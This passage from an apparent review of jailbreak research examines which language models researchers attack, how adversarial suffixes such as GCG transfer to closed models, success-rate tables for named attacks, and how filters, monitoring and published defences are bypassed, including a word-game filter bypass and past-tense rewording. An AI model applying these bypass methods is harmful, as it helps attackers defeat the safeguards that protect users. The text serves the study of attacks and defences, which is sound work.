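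Five studies are too few to give a rate, and they are not a random sample. Acknowledgements also miss some kinds of support. A group that pays for its API use from a general grant will thank the funding agency, and a cheap text-only attack may need no special funding. A better test would record the credits and computing acknowledged in every paper on a survey's list, then compare the models attacked in papers with and without that support.

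### How other scientists choose models

If jailbreak researchers chose much the same models as other scientists, the reason is probably something that affects all scientists. In *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, Dunivin (2026) searched 21 million papers for the names of language models. Classifiers then separated the papers that had used a model from those that only mentioned one, with 89% accuracy, leaving 157,446 papers published between January 2023 and June 2026.

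Dunivin divided these into papers that used a single family of models, such as GPT, and papers that used several. The single-family papers are more likely to apply a model to some other problem, and the others are more likely to compare models. The table gives the shares for the first half of 2026:

| Model family | Share of single-family papers | Share of papers using several families |
|---|---|---|
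| GPT | 44.2% | 64.6% |
| Qwen | 22.0% | 62.1% |
| Llama | 8.6% | 41.3% |
| Gemini | 6.2% | 32.9% |
| Claude | 4.0% | 24.4% |
| DeepSeek | 3.0% | 26.2% |
| Any open-weight family | 44.0% | 87.2% |

In 2023, GPT appeared in 80.9% of papers that used only one model family. Open-weight models have taken much of the share it lost after that. Chinese models, mainly Alibaba's Qwen, now account for about 60% of the open-weight use in these papers. Among papers that used several families, Llama's share peaked at 58.7% in 2024 and has since fallen.

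Most jailbreak papers test more than one model family, so the last column is the fairer comparison. In the lists by Xia and colleagues, 81% of papers attacked an open model, which seems ordinary next to Dunivin's 87.2%, although the two figures come from different years. Llama was more popular in jailbreak research than elsewhere. In 2024, 28 of the 38 jailbreak papers (74%) used some version of it, compared with 58.7% of papers across science that used several families.

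Where researchers work also affects their choice of model. After allowing for date and field, Dunivin found that papers from Chinese institutions had 2.23 times the odds of using an open-weight model. If 20% of other papers used one, for example, about 36% of papers from Chinese institutions would. By 2026, an estimated 37.1% of single-family papers from Chinese institutions used a Chinese open model, compared with 9.2% of papers with no visible link to China. For other open models, the figures were 15.0% and 18.5%. The remaining papers used closed models, about 48% of those from Chinese institutions and 72% of the others.

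Restricted access may be part of the reason, since OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their APIs in China. But Chinese researchers may also prefer Qwen for its price or its ability in Chinese, and Dunivin says their motives cannot be inferred from the data. Only about 40% of the Qwen papers from 2026 have a usable affiliation. A general commitment to open models seems an unlikely explanation, because researchers with that commitment should also have used Llama more often.

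*Science Is Falling Behind the Frontier* (Trišović, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) examined about 522,000 papers that cite a wider class of large pretrained models, including those that process images. Since 2019, 78% of the models that scientists adopted have been open. Use of closed models grew by 423% a year between 2020 and 2023, compared with 24% for open ones. Image models account for 62% of this use, so the totals are weak evidence about chat models.

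Trišović and colleagues found that in 2024 nearly three quarters of the models scientists adopted had fewer than a billion parameters, and that in every field the typical model was at least three years old. They suggest that cost and technical difficulty hold scientists back. Jailbreak researchers use larger and newer models. Even their small standard target, Llama 2-7B, has 7 billion parameters, and it was between a few months and a year and a half old when most of the papers on the lists appeared.

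The choice of model also depends on what researchers want to do with it. Xu, Ding and Bu (2025), in *Open and Closed Large Language Models in Healthcare*, counted 6,198 preprints from all fields, up to June 2024, that named a specific language model in the title or abstract. Of these, 48% named only closed models, 37% only open ones and 15% both. Interest in closed models rose faster after ChatGPT appeared, which they attributed to better performance and easy access through web pages and APIs. Machine learning researchers, who often want to retrain or modify a model, still preferred open ones, while those studying computers and society preferred closed ones. Jailbreak research includes both kinds of work, which may be why so many of its papers use both open and closed models.

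### Other explanations for the same targets

#### Technical need

Some attacks need gradients, so researchers cannot run them on closed models at any price. This requirement almost completely explains the white-box column in the table by Wu and colleagues, but it does not directly explain why 16 of the 23 black-box rows include an open model.

GCG, a white-box attack, may have drawn many studies of text-only attacks towards Llama and Vicuna, because researchers with a new attack usually compare it with older ones. Xia and colleagues found that GCG was the most common comparison, appearing in 27 papers, ahead of PAIR with 19. Running GCG for comparison requires at least one model with downloadable weights, even if the new attack uses only text.

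#### Popularity

ChatGPT had more than 100 million weekly users by the end of 2023, so a weakness in it mattered to many people and made a paper about it more striking. Longpre and colleagues say researchers prefer to test systems with millions of users.

Easy access and permission were probably not enough to make a model a common target. In early 2024, Longpre and colleagues recorded a public API for Cohere but none for Anthropic, and Cohere's usage policy explicitly allowed attacks. Yet none of the 67 papers on the lists by Xia and colleagues attacked a Cohere model, while 15 attacked a Claude model. Claude was better known, and researchers evidently found ways to reach it.

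Popularity explains the choice of open models less well. Vicuna was a university project with far fewer users than ChatGPT, yet 37 of the 67 papers used it.

#### Cost

Llama 2 gives the clearest evidence of how computing costs affected the choice of model, because Meta released three sizes on the same day under the same licence. The 7-billion-parameter version appears in 30 of the papers, the 13-billion version in nine and the 70-billion version in ten. Vicuna's 7-billion version also appears in more papers than its 13-billion version, 28 compared with 16. The sizes in each family differ in little except capability and the hardware they need, so the cost of computing probably influenced which models researchers attacked. Choosing smaller models also had some scientific justification, since Mazeika and colleagues found that attacks worked about equally well on small and large models from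 the same family.

API prices had no comparable effect. GPT-4 was much more expensive than GPT-3.5, yet 40 of the 54 papers with a closed target included some version of GPT-4. This fits the earlier estimate that many text-only attacks on 100 requests cost at most a few hundred dollars, so a group that can afford an attack can usually afford to run it on the better-known model.

#### Habit and publication

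Convenience also influences which tests researchers use. In *Benchmark of Benchmarks*, Chu, Shen and colleagues (2026) examined 31 safety benchmarks from the two years after ChatGPT's launch, 12 of them about jailbreaks. They spent more than 220 hours trying to run the published code, and only 39% of the benchmarks ran without changes. Benchmarks received more citations when their authors were prominent and when their code ran without changes, but measures of code quality made no clear difference.

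Citations are only a rough measure of use, and a correlation between working code and citations does not prove that the code caused them. If researchers do adopt whatever runs, the models in a popular benchmark's example scripts are likely to become the usual targets. Closed models can make benchmark code harder to keep running. For example, benchmarks that did not specify a version of OpenAI's Python library could stop working when OpenAI changed it.

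The incentive to publish may favour larger and more famous models. Trišović and colleagues found that, after adjusting for year and field, models ten times larger were associated with a journal impact factor 0.9 points higher and 1.2 times as many citations. That would push researchers towards GPT-4 and away from Llama 2-7B. But the statistical model for impact factor explains only about 9% of the variation between papers, and well-funded groups may both use larger models and publish in better journals for reasons unrelated to model size.

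The counts suggest that researchers chose closed models to attack because they were well known, and open models based on access and computing costs. They then seem to have kept using the same few models out of habit. The evidence is weakest for the influence of funding from AI companies, mostly because nobody has studied it systematically.

### Whether targets changed when access did

The order of events can help separate causes that the totals combine. If access influences which models researchers attack, their choices should change soon after access does.

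Vicuna is the strongest example of how open weights shaped the choice of target. Its makers built it from LLaMA's weights and released it about five weeks after Meta announced them. More than half of the papers on the lists by Xia and colleagues attacked Vicuna, and they would have needed a different target without those weights.

Researchers also took up later open models quickly. Zou and colleagues published GCG, with results on Llama 2, nine days after Meta released the model. Llama 3 came out in April 2024 and appears in eight of that year's 38 papers. Researchers took up closed models at a similar rate. Anthropic launched the Claude 3 models in March 2024, and five of the 38 papers attacked one. But a new release brings publicity as well as access, so these cases cannot show whether publicity or access attracted researchers.

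The share of papers that attacked only closed models fell from seven of 27 in 2023 to five of 38 in 2024, as more open chat models became available. At the 2023 rate, about ten of the 2024 papers would have done so. The fall fits the access explanation, but the numbers are so small that a change of a few papers in either year could remove most of the difference.

Changes to an API are a better test of the effect of access, because the model and its fame stay much the same. OpenAI's changes to log-probabilities and logit bias determined which searches worked on its models, and the lack of log-probabilities for Claude led Andriushchenko and colleagues to prefill its replies instead. These differences in access affected how researchers attacked a model, but there is no sign that they made researchers switch to another company's model.

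New open models can attract attackers quickly. DeepSeek published the weights of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025, and when Wu and colleagues wrote their survey, they could already describe four methods used against models of this kind. Researchers are much slower to abandon old models. Twenty-four papers still attacked Llama 2 in 2024, while eight attacked Llama 3. Of the four 2026 studies of open models described earlier, three used Llama 2, more than two years after its release.

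## Whether results on accessible models hold for the most used ones

Most people use ChatGPT and other closed services, while researchers have repeatedly studied Llama 2 and Vicuna. A weakness found on those two models could affect a closed service if the same prompt transfers, or if the method works when rerun against the service. Researchers have measured transfer and reruns separately, with rather different results.

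### Why an attack might transfer

Researchers who attacked image classifiers had long known that a picture altered to fool one model often fools another. One explanation, which Zou and colleagues take from that literature, is that models trained on similar data rely on the same fragile patterns. Chat models are trained on much the same web text, and some are trained on other models' outputs. Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT conversations, so it is in some sense a smaller copy of GPT-3.5.

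Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, looked for the cause inside the model. They used GCG, the gradient search for suffixes, on four open models: Vicuna-13B, Llama 2-7B, Qwen 2.5 3B and Llama 3.2 1B. For each model they made 100 suffixes for each of 100 harmful requests, then tried every suffix on the other 99 requests, which gave 990,000 tests per model. They measured how far suffix j moved request i away from the model's refusal direction v:

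$$\Delta_{ij} = \langle a_i, v\rangle - \langle a_{ij}, v\rangle$$

Here a_i is the model's activation for the request alone, and a_ij is its activation with the suffix added. Suffixes with a large Δ tended to work on more requests. Requests that only weakly activated the refusal direction without a suffix were also easier to jailbreak. Similarity of meaning between two requests explained less than 5% of the variation in success.

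These tests were mostly within a single model. They suggest that a suffix might transfer between models because it suppresses refusal in both, if the two represent refusal in a similar way. When Ball and colleagues compared models, suffixes made on Llama 3.2 worked better on Qwen, which has weaker safety training, than suffixes made on Qwen did on Llama 3.2.

### GCG on closed models

For their transfer test, Zou and colleagues optimised two suffixes on Vicuna-7B and Vicuna-13B together, using 25 harmful requests, and a third on those models plus two sizes of Guanaco. They then sent 388 other requests to five closed models:

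| Prompt | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 1.8% | 8.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Request plus an instruction to begin with "Sure, here's" | 5.7% | 13.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Better of the two Vicuna suffixes | 34.3% | 34.5% | 2.6% | 0% | 31.7% |
| Suffix from Vicuna and Guanaco | 47.4% | 29.1% | 37.6% | 1.8% | 36.1% |
| All three suffixes joined together | 79.6% | 24.2% | 38.4% | 1.3% | 14.4% |
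| Success with any of the four prompts above that use suffixes | 86.6% | 46.9% | 47.9% | 2.1% | 66.0% |

The last row is the most quoted and uses the loosest definition of success. It counts a request as a success if any of four suffixes worked. For PaLM 2, the team also checked eight replies to each prompt, so a request had up to 32 chances. Even so, a single suffix raised the success rate on GPT-3.5 from 1.8% to 47.4%, which is strong evidence of some transfer.

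The differences between companies are harder to explain. Zou and colleagues suspected that GPT-3.5 was more vulnerable because Vicuna was trained on its outputs, and proposed testing this with models trained on outputs from Claude and GPT-4. They found that suffixes optimised on LLaMA models trained on Claude's outputs transferred best on average to the closed models they tried, but this average doesn't show whether those suffixes worked better against Claude itself.

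They also found that over a 500-step search, the suffix kept improving on the open models, but its success on closed models rose for about the first half of the run and then fell. An attack tuned to get the highest score on Vicuna may therefore work less well on GPT-4.

### Attempts to reproduce the transfer

Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, repeated the experiment with 13 open models as targets. They made three suffixes from each of the same combinations of source models and scored the replies with Llama Guard instead of a list of refusal phrases. They reported the success rate with the suffix minus the rate without it, counting negative differences as zero.

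The average gain was zero on Llama 2-7B, Gemma 7B and one version of Starling-7B. The test was fairly easy, because the team used the same requests it had optimised the suffixes on. Some suffixes transferred to Guanaco-7B and MPT-7B. Suffixes made on Llama 2-7B failed on Llama 2-13B, and vice versa, although Meta had trained both in the same way.

Meade and colleagues think the type of safety training explains much of this. Llama 2, Gemma and Starling learned from human or automated preferences between replies, through RLHF or a related method, while Vicuna, Guanaco and Koala only imitated examples of good replies. Imitation taught some of these models to refuse plain requests, but suffixes still jailbroke them easily. Preference training can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-3.5 also had it and the team reproduced the transfer to that model. Zou and colleagues' explanation, that Vicuna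 is partly a copy of GPT-3.5, fits both results.

On GPT-4 the team saw little transfer, compared with 24% to 47% in the original study. The team drew no strong conclusion from this, since OpenAI might have patched the model without announcing it, and outsiders don't know which filters or system prompts are used with it. The two teams also used different judges and different suffixes, so the disagreement remains unexplained.

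### Which way attacks transfer best

In their May 2026 survey, Xu and colleagues measured transfer for 13 attacks, most of them text-only. They built prompts on four source models (DeepSeek-V3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3 8B) and tried them on three targets (Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.2 3B). If α is an attack's success rate on the source and η its rate on the target, the transfer ratio is

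$$\gamma = \frac{\eta}{\alpha}$$

A ratio of 1 means that the attack works equally well on both.

| Attack | Average success on the targets | Average transfer ratio |
|---|---|---|
| LLM-Adaptive (the EPFL template and search) | 43.4% | 0.46 |
| PAP (persuasion) | 35.8% | 0.90 |
| ReNeLLM (hides the request in a harmless task) | 32.3% | 0.43 |
| PAIR (one model rewrites prompts for another) | 28.4% | 1.34 |
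| DrAttack (splits the request into parts) | 11.4% | 2.62 |
| Best-of-N (random edits) | 4.1% | 0.42 |
| CipherChat (puts the request in code) | 3.7% | 0.14 |

Three attacks had average ratios above 1. Xu and colleagues suggest that this happens when the source model is more capable or more cautious than the target, since a prompt that nearly gets past a strict model may easily get past a lax one. The ratios exaggerate the effect, because a very low success rate on the source model makes the ratio very large. DrAttack succeeded on only 2.5% of requests to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so a target rate of 10% would give a ratio of 4. But the Llama 3.2 and Qwen result, which doesn't depend on a ratio, shows an effect in the same direction.

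Academics who build attacks on small open models and then try them on the best closed ones are therefore usually transferring attacks in the harder direction. The survey doesn't show how much harder, because all three of its targets have downloadable weights and it used a closed model only as a source.

### What a commercial service adds

Someone who downloads a model gets the weights and adds whatever software they like, while a company puts its model inside a larger system. That system can include filters on what users send, detectors on what the model writes, and monitoring of users' behaviour, such as how many requests they make (Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues, 2025, *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*). The company may also add a hidden system prompt, and it can change any of these parts without notice.

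A filter can reverse the ranking of two attacks. On Llama 3 8B without a filter, the EPFL attack succeeded on 97% of requests and PAIR on 37%. When Xu and colleagues put Llama Guard in front of the model, it blocked every EPFL prompt that had succeeded but none of PAIR's.

The filters may also differ between two products built on the same model. In 2023, Zou and colleagues noticed that Claude's chat page seemed to block many requests before they reached the model, while the API did not. They bypassed the filter with a word game that replaced key terms in the request. Anthropic now also runs classifiers on API requests to its strongest models, so jailbreaks tested on those models through the API have to get past the classifiers.

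Monitoring matters most for attacks that need many tries. PAIR can send dozens of prompts per request and the EPFL search thousands, whereas a suffix made on Vicuna needs only one attempt. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, note that a provider could easily spot someone sending large numbers of very similar prompts. Nobody monitors a model running on a researcher's own machine, so a success rate measured on Llama 2 doesn't reflect the risk of detection an attacker would face on ChatGPT.

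Model updates are the hardest part to study. Zou and colleagues warned OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic before publishing and expected their examples to stop working. According to Schwinn and colleagues, companies soon made some closed models resistant to the transferred suffixes, but outsiders can't tell whether they improved the models or just added a filter, which may leave the weakness in place.

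### Reading a success rate from Llama 2 or Vicuna

Running an attack separately on each model avoids the problem of transfer. Xu and colleagues did this with 13 attacks on ten models. Averaging their figures gives a success rate of 57% on the five open-weight models and 32% on the five closed ones. GPT-3.5, at 59%, raises the closed average. The rate was 23% on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 17% on OpenAI's o1-mini.

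An attack's success rate on an open model will usually be higher than on a recent closed one. The EPFL attack's rate fell from 97% on Llama 3 8B to 5% on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and zero on o1-mini. Part of that drop may be due to access, since the survey excluded prefilling, which the EPFL team had used to reach 100% on earlier Claude models. ReNeLLM's rate, however, rose from 66% on Llama to 79.5% on Claude. The rankings of the 13 attacks by success rate on Llama and on Claude have a correlation of only about 0.4.

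Availability of the weights isn't really the dividing line, either. Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreak Foundry*, had AI agents rebuild 30 published attacks and ran them all on ten models with the same requests and judge. The rebuilt attacks came within about six percentage points of the published success rates on average. These are the mean success rates the team reports for five of the targets:

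| Model | Weights | Mean success of 30 attacks |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | Open | 9.1% |
| GPT-5.1 | Closed | 29.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | Open | 71.4% |
| GPT-4o | Closed | 74.5% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Closed | 78.8% |

Jailbreak results on a company's open-weight model may not hold for its closed one. Attacks that present a request as code or some other formal structure succeeded 65% of the time on OpenAI's closed GPT-5.1 but 2% of the time on its open-weight gpt-oss-120b. Another attack succeeded on 82% of requests to gpt-oss-120b, although attacks on that model had a low success rate on average.

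GPT-5.1, the newest closed model in any of these comparisons, is older than GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4. Xu and colleagues found that newer closed models tended to resist jailbreaks better, but they didn't test any of these three.

A high attack success rate on Vicuna mainly shows that the attack can beat light safety training. A high rate on Llama 2 is more impressive because Meta trained that model much more heavily to refuse harmful requests. Neither rate predicts how often the attack will succeed on ChatGPT, but both should be more useful for comparing two attacks under identical conditions.

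Test conditions need to be nearly identical for a comparison between models to be reliable. Beyer and colleagues ran GCG on Llama 3.1 8B with several reasonable set-ups, varying details such as the compression of the weights and the template that formats the conversation. The success rate ranged from 71% to 85%, and leaving out the system message lowered it to 47%. They also compared two popular judges on more than five million replies, and the judges' verdicts could differ by up to 25% for particular attacks.

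### The complaint about small gains

Javier Rando argued in a 2025 post on ICLR Blogposts that jailbreak research had become "a new sort of ImageNet competition", referring to the image-recognition benchmark on which research groups spent years competing for slightly better accuracy. He objected to papers that vary a known method, apply it to models with a known weakness and report a success rate five points higher. He wrote that everyone already knew role-play and encoded text could defeat refusals, so another fictional scenario or another code taught the field little. He noted that researchers still tested defences with the original GCG rather than its slightly improved successors.

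If two attacks each succeed about half the time on separate sets of 100 requests, the standard error of the difference in their success rates is about seven points, so a five-point gain could easily be chance. Detecting a gain that small reliably would take well over 700 requests per attack. Testing both attacks on the same requests helps, but many papers use only 50 or 100 requests.

In his post, Rando asks researchers to look for new kinds of weakness, preferably in defences that people claim are strong or in new products. That advice fits poorly with the paper he wrote the same year with three colleagues. They complain there that silent updates prevent measurement, and that outsiders now test a whole system of filters and models when they used to test one well-defined model. They warn that another decade of such work "may fail to produce meaningful progress". The abstract of *Position: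 Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, is nearly identical, but says the work "may be failing" to do so.

The two pieces of advice are compatible if they apply to different kinds of study. One successful attack is enough to show that a product has a new weakness, even if the company patches it the next day. To show that attacks or defences are getting better, researchers need a target that stays the same.

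#### Replies

Some of Rando's colleagues told him that even incremental papers draw people into the field and build knowledge that might lead to a breakthrough. He largely agreed, but thought they should work on more promising problems where possible. Others said that authors can't judge the importance of their own work, and he accepted that reviewers should help. A third group thought the field might be making progress, since systems had become harder to break in practice. He attributed most of the added difficulty to the many components of closed systems and said that people had still broken every system in some way.

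Another reply is that open models are worth attacking for their own sake, because scientists and companies use them widely. Schwinn and colleagues add that nobody yet knows how to make even a 7-billion-parameter model robust. This is a good defence of work on models that people still run, but a weaker defence of more tests on Vicuna.

Schwinn and colleagues also make the strongest case for testing on models that don't change. They think academics should stop chasing the highest success rate on the latest commercial model and study open models instead, so that others can repeat the work. For questions that require a closed model, they suggest that companies offer research APIs with model versions guaranteed to stay the same for a set period.

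Beyer and colleagues concede that simplified experiments can miss real dangers. For example, people found that putting a harmful request into the past tense was enough to jailbreak most leading models, a weakness that automated attacks had missed. Researchers who study only simplified, reproducible problems might never have tried it. Beyer and colleagues also note that machine learning has often advanced quickly with flawed benchmarks, so better measurement may be less essential than its supporters think.

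### Defences that had looked strong

Published defences face a similar problem, because their inventors usually test them on old attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr and colleagues, a group of 14 that included staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, designed new attacks against 12 recent defences. These attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most of the inventors had reported success rates close to zero.

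| Type of defence | Results of the new attacks |
|---|---|
| Extra instructions in the prompt (3 defences) | Above 95% for all three; older attacks had managed as little as 1% on two of them |
| Training on known attacks (3) | 96% to 100% |
| Separate filter models (4) | Above 90% for three, 71% for the fourth |
| Hidden checks that the attacker isn't supposed to know about (2) | 95% for one when the attacker knew how it worked; the attack also got past the other in every case |

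The team used four general methods. One followed gradients, one trained a language model by reinforcement learning to write better attacks, and one used a language model to search for attacks by repeatedly modifying the most promising prompts. The fourth was a public competition with more than 500 human participants. In a subset of tests where the two could be compared, the automated search succeeded in 69% of cases and the human participants together succeeded in all of them. The team considered gradient methods the least reliable and recommended working directly with text, which doesn't require access to the model's weights.

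Ten of the 12 defences mainly targeted prompt injection, so the study provides less evidence about jailbreaks. The two aimed at jailbreaks did no better. One of them, Circuit Breakers, trains a model to resist attacks. When Xu and colleagues tested it on Llama 3 8B against 13 existing attacks, it cut the success rate by 77% on average. Nasr and colleagues reached a 100% success rate against it using reinforcement learning.

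The researchers assumed an attacker with a lot of computing power because they wanted to know whether the defences could fail, not how much it would cost to break them. A defence that fails under those conditions could still stop a less determined attacker, and the researchers say filters are useful for that. But a university group with one graphics card and $1,000 in credits may not be able to repeat the attacks, and so might wrongly conclude that a defence works.

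The team tested one of the filters, Google's commercial product Model Armor, together with the closed model Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the attack succeeded more than 90% of the time. However, the search had access to the filter's decision on each attempt and its confidence in that decision. An attacker who saw only a refusal would have had much less information to guide the next attempt.
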